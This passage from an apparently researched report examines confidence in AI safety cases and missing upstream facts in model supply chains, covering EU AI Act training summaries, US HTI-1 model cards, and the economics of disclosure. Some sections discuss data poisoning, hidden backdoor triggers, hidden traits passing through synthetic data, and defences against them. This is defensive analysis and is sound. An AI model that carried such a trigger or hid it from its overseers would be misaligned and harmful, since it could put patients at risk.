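Several researchers have since tried to answer this criticism. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby expect that it does not apply to their method. They calculate confidence conservatively, and only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. In the example of the faulty proof, a reviewer would have to deal with the proof before anyone calculated an average. But Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the figures mean little in absolute terms, and recommend them mainly for comparing versions of an argument or finding its weakest parts.

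Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, rate each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. An assessor may choose "true" or "false" only if the evidence is consistent and representative, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method behind it is sound. If any necessary claim is uncertain, so is the main claim, and strong evidence for other claims cannot compensate. This rating system would have caught the faulty proof, but nobody had tested it on a real safety case when they published it.

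Practitioners mostly share the NASA researchers' doubts. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. All 19 relied on some form of review, 12 had searched for defeaters and nine had used checklists.

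Some participants did not trust the methods to give correct results, and others doubted that experts could turn what they knew into reliable numbers. One worried about having to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who know little about the method may trust it. The only supporter had found that experts give more useful estimates when they can react to a proposed figure, even an arbitrary one.

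The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners will accept than of what works. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional networks, and only two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system. Participants also saw problems with qualitative methods, such as not knowing when to stop looking for defeaters.

### Confidence in a safety case for frontier AI

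Barrett and colleagues tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method on part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The claim was that if criminals used the model for a new kind of cyberattack, its developer would notice and take the model offline within seven days. To do so, the developer would have to detect the attack, revise its safety case and carry out an emergency shutdown, each within a set time.

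If all the supporting claims have to be true, there are two simple ways to combine them. When the claims are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied:

P(main claim) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The other method adds up the doubts, and gives a lower limit that holds even if the claims depend on one another:

P(main claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

Barrett and colleagues gave the three stages illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives 0.43, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower limit of 0.3. Neither figure includes doubts about the reasoning that connects the claims. With that reasoning included, this part of the argument had seven components. To be 95% confident in the claim about the seven days, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 components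 would need 99.95% confidence in each.

For C, adding the doubts is safer than multiplying, because its gaps about B's work are unlikely to be independent.

Barrett and colleagues consider such high confidence very hard to achieve, especially for predictions. They suggest having language models simulate a panel of experts to make the estimates more reproducible. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong; Graydon and Holloway point out that someone who always reported medium confidence would be perfectly consistent.

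Their example also shows a problem with unknown hazards. An assessor has to rate any remaining doubt about whether the developer would detect a new kind of attack, but cannot say how probable or harmful an attack would be if nobody has imagined it. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that the system can cope with problems its developer did not foresee. C has the same difficulty with hidden triggers.

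### Choosing a rule for each gap

When a fact is missing, an assessor could assume the worst, give a range, describe the risk in words or refuse to rate it. Each approach can be useful, but each can also lead the assessor to reject every system built on someone else's model.

Assuming the worst works well if the design limits the harm. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, explains the idea with a formula for the probability that a system fails:

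P(failure) = P(failure if the system has a fault) × P(the system has a fault)

Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that the software had a fault, and then required extensive tests to show that the probability that faulty software would fail was below one in 1,000. Aircraft guidance seems to assume instead that a faulty system will fail. To keep the most serious failures below one in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would then need 99.9999999% confidence that the system had no faults, which Rushby calls "completely implausible".

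C can treat a dangerous habit in B's data as the fault and assume that it exists. If the model writes its own advice on doses, C can't put a useful limit on the harm. With the approved list, C can estimate how often the model would get a chance to cause harm. Suppose patients ask about doses in 20,000 conversations a month. The assistant recognised the question in all 1,200 tests, so it should miss at most about 0.25% of the questions, or 50 a month, and these would reach the model. Suppose C also tests the filter that blocks amounts of medicine, and it stops all 150 dangerous replies in the test. At most about 2% of such replies should then get through, or one dangerous dose a month.

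This result doesn't require C to know anything about B's generator. It combines two 95% bounds, and their 5% error rates add up, so the result has 90% confidence. It also depends on both tests resembling real use. If one dangerous dose a month is too many, C can improve the filter or test it more. A hidden trigger could still stop the assistant from recognising questions about doses, which would leave the filter as the only protection.

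Ranges are most useful when every value in them leads to the same decision. If C would accept up to one missed emergency in 500 conversations, every value in a range from 0 to one in 600 is acceptable. A range from 0 to one in 100 includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, so more tests could help C decide. If the range for a hidden trigger is 0 to 100%, and the clinic always decides by the upper end, no language model could pass.

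A description in words can include the reasons for a rating, so another assessor can challenge them. "Medium risk" alone is no better than an unexplained number. But under Hafver and colleagues' strict rule, a single unresolved "uncertain" prevents acceptance, and C will never resolve every doubt about A's and B's work. Hafver and colleagues allow an assessor to treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. C can assume that clinics use its fixed instructions, because its software enforces this, but not that B's data is harmless.

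Refusing to give a rating is reasonable if C has no relevant evidence, but someone still has to decide how to handle the risk. Blocking release whenever a risk is unrated is as restrictive as assuming the worst. Leaving unrated risks out of the total counts them as zero, so C benefits from knowing less. C should therefore attach a consequence to each missing rating, such as prohibiting a particular use.

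C's risk assessment could apply a different rule to each gap:

| What C does not know | Rule | What C writes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether B's data taught the model a dangerous habit about doses | Assume the worst | We assume it did. The approved list and the filter should let through at most about one dangerous dose a month. |
| How often the assistant misses an emergency in ordinary use | Give a range | Between 0 and 1 in 600 conversations, based on 1,800 tests in English without a failure. |
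| Whether a hidden trigger could make it miss an emergency | Describe the risk in words | Uncertain. We have no evidence either way, and a missed emergency could be fatal. |
| How the assistant behaves in Spanish | Refuse a rating | Not rated. Clinics may not offer it to patients who write in Spanish. |

The entry about a hidden trigger still leaves a serious risk without a limit. C could add a simple program that displays the emergency number whenever a patient's message contains a phrase such as "chest pain", whatever the model writes. C could then assume that the trigger exists and test how many emergencies the program misses.

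## What do laws and regulators require when upstream facts are missing?

C could choose how to treat the gaps when it wrote its own risk assessment, but the law determines some of what A, B and C must disclose. If the clinics are in the European Union, the company that trained the original model has most of the duties. If they are in the United States, the maker of the clinics' health records software has had to describe the predictive tools in that software, but that duty ends on 28 December 2026.

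### Who owes information under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The *provider* of such a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

Under Article 53, a provider must give companies that build systems on its model documentation describing the model's capabilities and limits. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models includes a Model Documentation Form for recording this information. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

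Providers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. These providers must still publish the summary of training content, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

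If A's model qualifies for the exemption, Article 53 does not require A to tell C how it tested the model. The exemption removes this requirement for the models that other firms can most easily fine-tune and pass on, which probably have some of the longest supply chains.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment left the provisions for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the law firm Heuking (2026).

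The amendment did delay the duties for many *high-risk systems*, which the Act regulates because of what people use them for. These duties now start in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If C's assistant counts as high-risk, C will have duties of its own, but not before December 2027.

### What A would have to publish

Suppose A released its model in the EU in June 2026. Its summary would have to cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. A would have to name and link to each large public dataset, list the websites that supplied the most text, describe the languages, and state whether it used data from its own customers. C's component inventory records that A refused to list its datasets, but A would still have to publish the summary, so C should look for it before asking again.

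The summary would still leave many sources unnamed. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that A used. If A used public datasets with 10 trillion tokens of text in total, it could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed and describe it only in general terms. For text that A itself collected from the web, it would have to list only the top 10% of websites by amount of text, and a small company can list fewer.

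Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their experiments with 250 poisoned documents, and that many could easily come from a dataset or website below these thresholds. If somebody later found poisoned pages on a small website, A's summary would probably not show whether A had trained on them.

The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It also expects downstream firms to use the summary to judge how diverse the training data is. But the template has no section for safety tests, so C would still not learn from the summary which hazards or languages A had tested.

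The template also protects trade secrets. For data licensed from its owners, A has to disclose only that it has licences and what type of content they cover. A has to name a private dataset from another source only if the dataset is already publicly known. It does not have to give the exact mix of sources, and it can state the amount of text as a range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The Commission weighed secrecy against disclosure once, for all providers, so A does not have to justify each item it keeps secret. The template guarantees C a minimum of information but does not entitle it to more, even if the name of one dataset would affect C's safety case.

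### Would B have to name its generator?

The template's section on synthetic data covers what C most wants to learn from B. A provider that trained a model on another model's output must name that other model if it is available on the EU market, and link to its summary if there is one. For any other model that generated training data, including the provider's own unreleased models, the provider must supply some information, including a general description of that model's training data if the provider knows it and copyright holders or others need it to exercise their rights.

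A provider can still comply without naming every model that influenced its data. A provider that downloads a public dataset of synthetic text reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to name the model that generated the text. The synthetic data section also excludes models that clean or enrich data, so SmolLM3's makers, for example, probably would not have to mention their Llama-trained filter there.

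B would have to complete this section only if the law treated it as a provider. Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, an indicator of a significant change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If a downstream developer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a fixed number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), as the law firm Freshfields explains.

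| Original model | Figure to assume | Modification that makes a firm a provider |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | More than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | More than about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. A firm that does not know the original figure therefore has to treat the model as if it were among the smallest general-purpose models, which lowers the threshold. Suppose A used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B used 10²³. If B knows A's figure, the threshold is 10²⁴, well above what B used. Otherwise, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²², and B becomes a provider. B can avoid this by getting the figure from A or making a sound estimate, so the default gives it a reason to find out. Under the voluntary guidance on component inventories, by contrast,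 a supplier may do better by writing "unknown".

In practice, the default rarely changes the outcome. A common approximation for the FLOP needed to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If A's model has 8 billion parameters and B fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens, B used about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 7,000 times less than the lower default threshold. B would have to train on about 700 billion tokens to exceed that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls below it. B and C would therefore almost certainly not be providers, and Article 53 would not oblige B to name its generator.

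Cursor's Composer 2 could be an exception. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's training, which is about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it probably counts as a provider. Its summary would then have to name the base model, Kimi K2.5, which Cursor at first did not name, if that model was also on the EU market.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to summarise only the data it used for the modification. It names the original model and links to that model's summary, if one exists. This spares the modifier from describing data it has never seen, but the modifier's customers learn nothing about the earlier data if the original developer published no summary.

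Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a firm's successive modifications count together toward the threshold. A firm that modified a model in three rounds of training, each using a fifth of the compute used to train the original, would stay below the threshold each time but use 60% of that amount in total.

C could also become a provider without doing much training. If an upstream developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the firm that brings the model to the EU market becomes the provider instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If A's licence excluded the EU and C sold its assistant to clinics there, C might have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen. C would have to get the information from A or choose a different base model.

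### What an EU provider does when it lacks a fact

The Commission's notice gives clear instructions for gaps only for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. If the provider of such a model cannot supply some of the information despite its best efforts, it should "clearly state and justify" the gap in its summary. It has to show that the information is unavailable or that retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The template has optional comment boxes where the provider can explain this. An entry might read:

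> We cannot list the websites we collected text from in 2022, because our contractor deleted its records in 2023. We asked the contractor for a copy on 4 May 2026, and it confirmed that none exists.

A reader can see from this that asking again would be pointless. The disproportionate burden exception is easier to abuse because the notice does not specify how much effort a provider must make. Under the notice, trade secrecy does not justify a gap, since the template already allows for secrets.

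A could not use this exception for a model it released in June 2026. For newer models, the template calls for the answer "not known" only for the collection dates of public datasets. Providers can also limit some details, such as the regions the data came from, to what is practicable to obtain. A provider that does not know what its generator was trained on can leave the description out, and readers will not know whether the provider lacked the information or considered it unnecessary.

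Treating newer models more strictly makes sense for a provider's own work, because the provider knew about the law and could keep records, but it makes less sense for facts that only another company has. If B were a provider and no longer knew which model generated its data, it could explain this in a comment box, but nothing in the notice would excuse leaving out the model's name.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and demand changes. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office will not check whether a provider trained on a particular work, so it could easily miss an omitted dataset.

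### A US rule on which gaps to flag

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health records software. Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified software that includes a predictive tool to offer users 31 facts about the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out this list, often called a model card, which covers the tool's purpose, funding, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance. The software's maker must also analyse and reduce the tool's risks.

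The rule covers tools that learn from training data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation to support a decision. Suppose a records company includes C's assistant in its software to recommend which patient messages a nurse should answer first. The company would have to supply the 31 facts even though C built the assistant, because ONC's *Decision support interventions* clarifies that the company is accountable for any tool it includes. If a clinic added the assistant instead, the records company would not have to supply anything about it.

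For 11 of the 31 facts, the company must say when information is unavailable. These 11 facts concern tests on data from a different source, evidence about patients' health, results at the clinic itself, and plans for updating the tool. For the other 20, the rule requires complete and up-to-date descriptions and has no procedure for missing information. The table shows how some of these requirements would apply to C's assistant.

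| Fact | Can the company mark it as unavailable? | What the company could write |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | No | Sorts patient messages for nurses |
| Rules for including or excluding training data | No | C's rules for its own data, but no details about A's or B's |
| Relevance of the training data to the clinic | No | C's own data comes from similar clinics, but the rest is uncertain |
| Who tested the tool on data from another source | Yes | Not available |
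| Accuracy at the clinic | Yes | Not available until the clinic measures it |

This division suits a traditional tool, such as a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. The developer knows what data went into the program but may not have tested it at another hospital. But when a tool is built on someone else's language model, the training data is often the hardest thing to describe. The G7's guidance on AI inventories has the same weakness.

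ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) describes the more flexible rule ONC originally proposed, under which software would have had to indicate when any fact about another party's tool was unavailable. The records company could then have marked A's training data as unavailable. Under the final rule, the company has a reason to demand the information from C, and C has a reason to demand it from A and B. If they refuse, the company has to drop the assistant or hope that a vague description is enough.

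"Not available" also doesn't show why a fact is missing. The records company could use it both for a test that nobody ran and for one whose results C refuses to share. However, the company must replace the entry with the information once somebody generates it, as Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* explains.

The software must also let authorised users edit the list and add facts of their own, so a clinic could add an entry such as "generator of B's synthetic data: asked and refused".

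### The repeal of the US rule

ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had planned to cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but cut only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule also removes the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the complete removal of both the required facts about predictive tools and the risk management duties. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department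 of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements apply until then.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance work discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover algorithm safety. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee these tools. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many of these tools are outside the Food and Drug Administration's medical device review. For those tools, the remaining federal protection is a rule against discrimination, which would not help a clinic find out which model generated B's data.

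Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they require the 31 facts when they buy a tool and whenever its model is updated. A clinic could improve on the old rule by letting C mark any of the 31 facts as missing if it gives a reason and the date it asked for the fact. The contract would bind only C, so it could require C to ask B for the generator's name but couldn't require B to answer.

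### What each approach would make the firms write

When facts are missing, lawmakers and regulators have required an explanation, required a flag, set a default or said nothing. No law applies all of these approaches to firms A, B and C. The table shows what each firm would write if a law did.

| Approach | Existing example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the gap | EU summaries for older models | Which training records it lacks, and why | Why it cannot name the generator, if it kept no record | Nothing, because it has its own data |
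| Flag the gap | 11 of the facts in HTI-1 | "Not available" for tests outside its own data | "Not available" for the same tests | "Not available" for results at the clinics |
| Apply a default | EU guidelines on computing effort | Nothing, because it knows its own figure | "We assumed 10²³ FLOP for A's model" | The same, if it cannot estimate the figure |
| Say nothing | EU law on small modifications, and HTI-5 | Whatever it chooses | Whatever it chooses | Whatever its contract with the clinics requires |

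An explanation is the most useful of these to a clinic, because it shows whether anyone could still supply the missing fact. It also takes the most work to check, since an outsider has to judge whether the company made its best efforts. Software can check for a flag, but the flag doesn't give a reason.

Of these approaches, only a default gives a firm an answer to act on while the fact is missing. The EU could choose one for computing effort because a low number is clearly the cautious assumption. No number can stand in for a missing name, but a regulator could still set a cautious rule. For example, it could require a firm that cannot identify the generator of its synthetic data to assume that the generator is related to the firm's own base model, the case in which experiments have most often found hidden traits passing from one model to another. B or C would then have to test for such traits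 or keep the model away from tasks where those traits could cause serious harm.

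## Does stating ignorance change what developers and readers do?

Where the law does not require firm B to name its generator, B will decide based on what it stands to gain or lose. The clinics that buy from B influence that decision, because B has little reason to answer if they treat a missing answer as harmless. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about a product than buyers do.

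### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom each showed that, in theory, buyers can learn everything from sellers who are free to stay silent, a result known as *unravelling*.

Suppose five suppliers offer models to clinics. Each supplier has tested its model and given it a different safety score from 1 to 5, and each point is worth €1,000 to a clinic. A supplier can publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

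If clinics offered every silent supplier €3,000, the average value, the suppliers with scores of 4 and 5 would publish their scores to get a better price. The remaining three models would be worth €2,000 on average, so clinics would lower their offer to that amount. The supplier with a score of 3 would then publish too, the offer would fall to €1,500, and the supplier with a score of 2 would follow. Only the worst supplier would stay silent, and every clinic could work out its score.

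By this reasoning, a clinic could assume the worst about anything B leaves out. The argument works only if publishing costs little, suppliers cannot lie, clinics draw the right conclusion from silence, and everyone knows that the supplier has the information.

### When a supplier may really not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed a reason why managers might keep quiet even when disclosure would not harm their business. If outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information, they can't be sure that silence means bad news.

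To see why, add five suppliers that never tested their models. These models are also worth €3,000 on average, but their suppliers have no score to publish and cannot prove that they have none. The suppliers with scores of 1 and 2 can now stay silent and pass as untested. The seven silent suppliers' models are worth an average of

(5 × €3,000 + €1,000 + €2,000) ÷ 7 ≈ €2,570

The supplier with a 3 still does better by publishing, so the unravelling stops there. The two worst suppliers get more than their models are worth, and the five that really don't know get less. In the same way, an honest firm that writes "never recorded" in an inventory is undervalued because other firms write it falsely.

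Penalties for nondisclosure can discourage disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who has to compensate buyers if an investigator discovers that the seller hid something. In the model, larger damages lead the seller to disclose less often over a wide range of conditions, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product.

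Suppose investigators catch half of the suppliers that hide a score, and each one they catch has to repay the full amount that the clinic overpaid. The price *P* of a silent supplier's model then has to satisfy

7*P* = €15,000 + €3,000 + ½ × (2*P* − €3,000)

which gives €2,750. If there were another supplier whose model was worth €2,700, it would have published its score when silence brought €2,570, but now it would gain by hiding it.

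This effect depends on buyers receiving the money, so a fine paid to the state would not raise the price of a silent supplier's model. It also matters less where money cannot undo the harm. For example, expecting to win damages later is not a good reason for a clinic to accept an unexplained gap in the documentation about drug doses.

### How people respond to silence

Experiments suggest that readers are too trusting even when the supplier certainly has the information. In the game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender with private information could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act in response. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had left out, and the senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

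Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. A clinic usually lacks such feedback, because it may never learn which model generated B's data and so never discover its mistake.

A supplier can also mislead readers without leaving anything blank. In the *Spin Doctors* experiment, senders could disclose any range that contained the true value. They tended to choose a range that ruled out worse values but left room for better ones, and this systematically misled some receivers. A supplier whose model refuses 91% of dangerous requests could do the same by writing "more than 90%", which is also true of a model that refuses 99%.

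Another method is to choose which results to show. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* by letting informed senders select verifiable evidence from a larger pool. If A ran ten safety tests and published the best three, nothing in its model card would look missing, so C would have to ask how many tests A ran.

The form of the document may also affect what suppliers disclose. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders revealed more bad news when they could disclose two facts about themselves instead of one. They expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two, but receivers did not become more suspicious. This modestly supports templates that put several questions side by side. A developer may answer more fully because it expects readers to notice a blank, even if few do.

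### Pretending not to know

A supplier can falsely claim ignorance to hide what it knows. In *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017) tested how this option changes the effect of fines for lying. Some senders in their experiment really were uninformed, so a claim of ignorance was believable. When informed senders could only tell the truth or lie, a fine for lying made them more truthful. When they could also claim ignorance, the fine did not increase truth-telling, because many senders who would otherwise have lied claimed ignorance instead.

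The fine did not apply to claims of ignorance because outsiders would struggle to prove them false. A law or contract that punishes only false statements would likewise encourage a dishonest B to write "unknown".

Part of the reason seems to be psychological. Respondents to a survey by Khalmetski and colleagues judged a direct lie to be worse than a false claim of ignorance. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) compared several ways of deceiving in three experiments with 3,615 participants. A sender learned that the correct answer was blue but earned more if the receiver chose red. Each sender could either tell the truth or use one form of deception: a direct lie, a claim not to know, a partial truth or silence.

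Senders used partial truths and silence significantly more often than direct lies. They also claimed ignorance more often than they lied directly, but that difference was not statistically significant. When senders knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, the gaps between direct lies and the other forms of deception narrowed considerably. Concern about reputation therefore explains some of the senders' preference for evasion over direct lies.

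The receivers' reactions are more encouraging for explicit labels. Receivers were most likely to believe a direct lie, and a partial truth persuaded them significantly more than silence or a claim of ignorance did. If clinics react the same way, "B did not name the generator" is less likely to mislead them than "B trained its model on carefully filtered synthetic text", even if both statements are true.

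### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A firm may worry that customers will trust it less if it admits what it doesn't know. Research on news and official statistics suggests that this loss of trust is usually small, at least when the author can state the uncertainty as a range.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. They added uncertainty to short news texts, either in words or as a numerical range, on subjects that included climate change and immigration. People's existing views affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

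*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey experiment with 10,519 people. Some saw a COVID-19 statistic with a range, and others saw the same statistic without one. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

Older studies found more divided reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. Across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. A few customers will therefore probably think less of a firm that states its uncertainty.

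For C, these results apply best to the 95% bound on dangerous answers, because it is a number. They apply less well to the name of B's generator, because C cannot give a range for a missing name, and a reader who knows that B refused to supply it may blame B, C or neither.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to engineers and regulators. The review describes focus groups about breast cancer screening in which women with less education found a confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less. Women with more education were more accepting of the interval and generally wanted patients to see it. This suggests technical readers would mind uncertainty less, but they may still misinterpret it, since even researchers and statisticians often misread confidence intervals.

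Trust is also an incomplete measure of success. C's warning about Spanish has worked if the clinics stop offering the assistant to patients who write in Spanish, whether or not the clinics trust C more for including it.

### What developers do about models they reuse

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied professional readers more directly in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, surveyed another 86, and examined 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

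In the survey, 96% of respondents rated checking the content of a model's pre-training data as very or extremely important. But only three of the 16 interviewees described examining datasets, and five described looking up safety-related information about the model. Eight relied on the companies that supplied their models to follow good safety practices, and four relied on outside resources such as popular models and datasets.

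The contrast is striking but imprecise, because the survey and interviews involved different people, and an interviewee may have checked a dataset without mentioning it. The survey also had no question about how often people examined datasets, since it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees said they had tested their models for safety in some way, as C had, though the effort varied widely. One chose some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe, while others combined automatic measures with human review.

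Poor documentation and a shortage of staff were the two highest-rated obstacles in the survey. Yet 24% to 34% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, gave low priority to documenting their own work. Many downstream developers are upstream of someone else, so they may be passing on the problem they complain about. One interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. C could use a statement of ignorance the same way, by telling customers that it does not know something and leaving them to deal with the consequences.

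The incident figures cannot settle how often upstream data causes harm, so they cannot show that developers neglect it because it is seldom to blame. Gao and colleagues linked only four of the 874 incidents to pre-training data, compared with 440 to unreliable models. However, most reports describe what users saw, and users rarely know the cause. If B's data made C's assistant miss an emergency, a news report would probably describe the missed emergency, and a researcher would classify the model as unreliable.

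Developers of medical products may be more careful than this study suggests. Only two of the 16 interviewees worked on safety-critical systems, and the researchers recruited five through their own professional contacts. But participants described their own habits and may have exaggerated how careful they are.

### Reasons not to ask and not to tell

C might avoid asking B about safety tests because a bad answer would create work and perhaps legal liability. If B replied that its version often gave dangerous doses, C could no longer claim it had no warning. If C does not ask, it can truthfully write "unknown".

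*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent from nuclear power. Research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while the industry went through its formal compliance procedures. The case shows that an organisation can complete the required paperwork and still avoid learning about problems it would have to act on.

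Ignorance may be a weaker legal defence than it seems. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 US case in which the court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court might decide that C should have emailed B before giving patients advice about medicines, even if few of C's competitors do so. The argument would be weaker if B was almost certain to refuse to answer the question.

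B may have legitimate reasons for refusing. Its choice of generator and how it filtered the text could be trade secrets. Naming every data source could show an attacker which websites to poison before B trains its next model. B might also fear being sued if the generator's licence restricts the use of its output, or if a list of datasets would help copyright holders prove that B copied their work. These reasons could justify limiting who sees the answer, but they do not reduce the danger that the missing information poses to a patient.

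C has little power to insist, because it is a small firm that downloaded a free model and cannot threaten to stop paying. By contrast, Kierans and colleagues wrote about companies that build the most advanced models, and regulators and insurers can pressure those companies directly. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 74% of respondents agreed that a lack of money and time made safety work difficult, and 83% said the same about a lack of staff.

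### Does required disclosure help readers?

If voluntary disclosure fails, a regulator could require it, though critics doubt that this helps the people it is supposed to protect. Khalmetski and colleagues cite work on consumer finance by Barr and others and by Campbell, who warn that required disclosure may not lead to better financial decisions. Customers may be unable to use the information, and a company can still find ways to steer them towards a bad choice. A patient who opened C's system card before asking about a rash would also have difficulty using the information in it.

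The objection is weaker for specialist readers. A clinic's purchasing staff choose software as part of their job, and they can refuse to buy a product and share what they learn with other clinics. Software can search inventories, so an inventory can be useful even if nobody reads it when it arrives.

Still, the developers whom Gao and colleagues studied were specialists too, and half of the interviewees trusted their suppliers to follow safe practices. Expertise helps only if the specialist has time to read the document and a decision to make after reading it. A rule that only adds fields is unlikely to change much. A rule is more likely to work if a missing answer has a consequence, as in C's risk assessment.

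Required disclosure could also help by changing the author's behaviour. If C has to record whether it asked B about safety tests, someone at C has to ask or admit that nobody did. This benefit does not depend on patients reading the disclosure, but measuring it would require studying real firms.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Fairly simple measures have the best experimental support. Receivers can become more sceptical of silence when they get repeated feedback. Senders disclose more bad news when asked about two facts instead of one, and they find evasion less attractive relative to a direct lie when told that others will learn of the evasion. Companies could apply these findings by telling customers what past gaps concealed, asking related questions together and publishing the results of later checks. But the experiments used simple games, and a company with lawyers and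 trade secrets may behave differently.

Safety-critical industries have long used other measures, but not in controlled experiments. Aviation software standards require developers to document their work throughout a product's life so that authorities can audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that these requirements have encouraged innovation by making liability more predictable. They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. These are informed opinions about nuclear operators, so they do not establish that a firm like C would pay less for insurance.

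Kierans and colleagues propose capping liability for AI developers that obtain certification. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. A cap could reward companies for looking into uncomfortable questions, but it would not limit the harm. If the cap were too low, victims would bear the remaining cost.

For missing facts about upstream models, the following remedies are still proposals.

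A record of enquiries, like the dated one in C's inventory, makes it harder for C to claim an effort it did not make, but C could still choose questions that are easy to answer.

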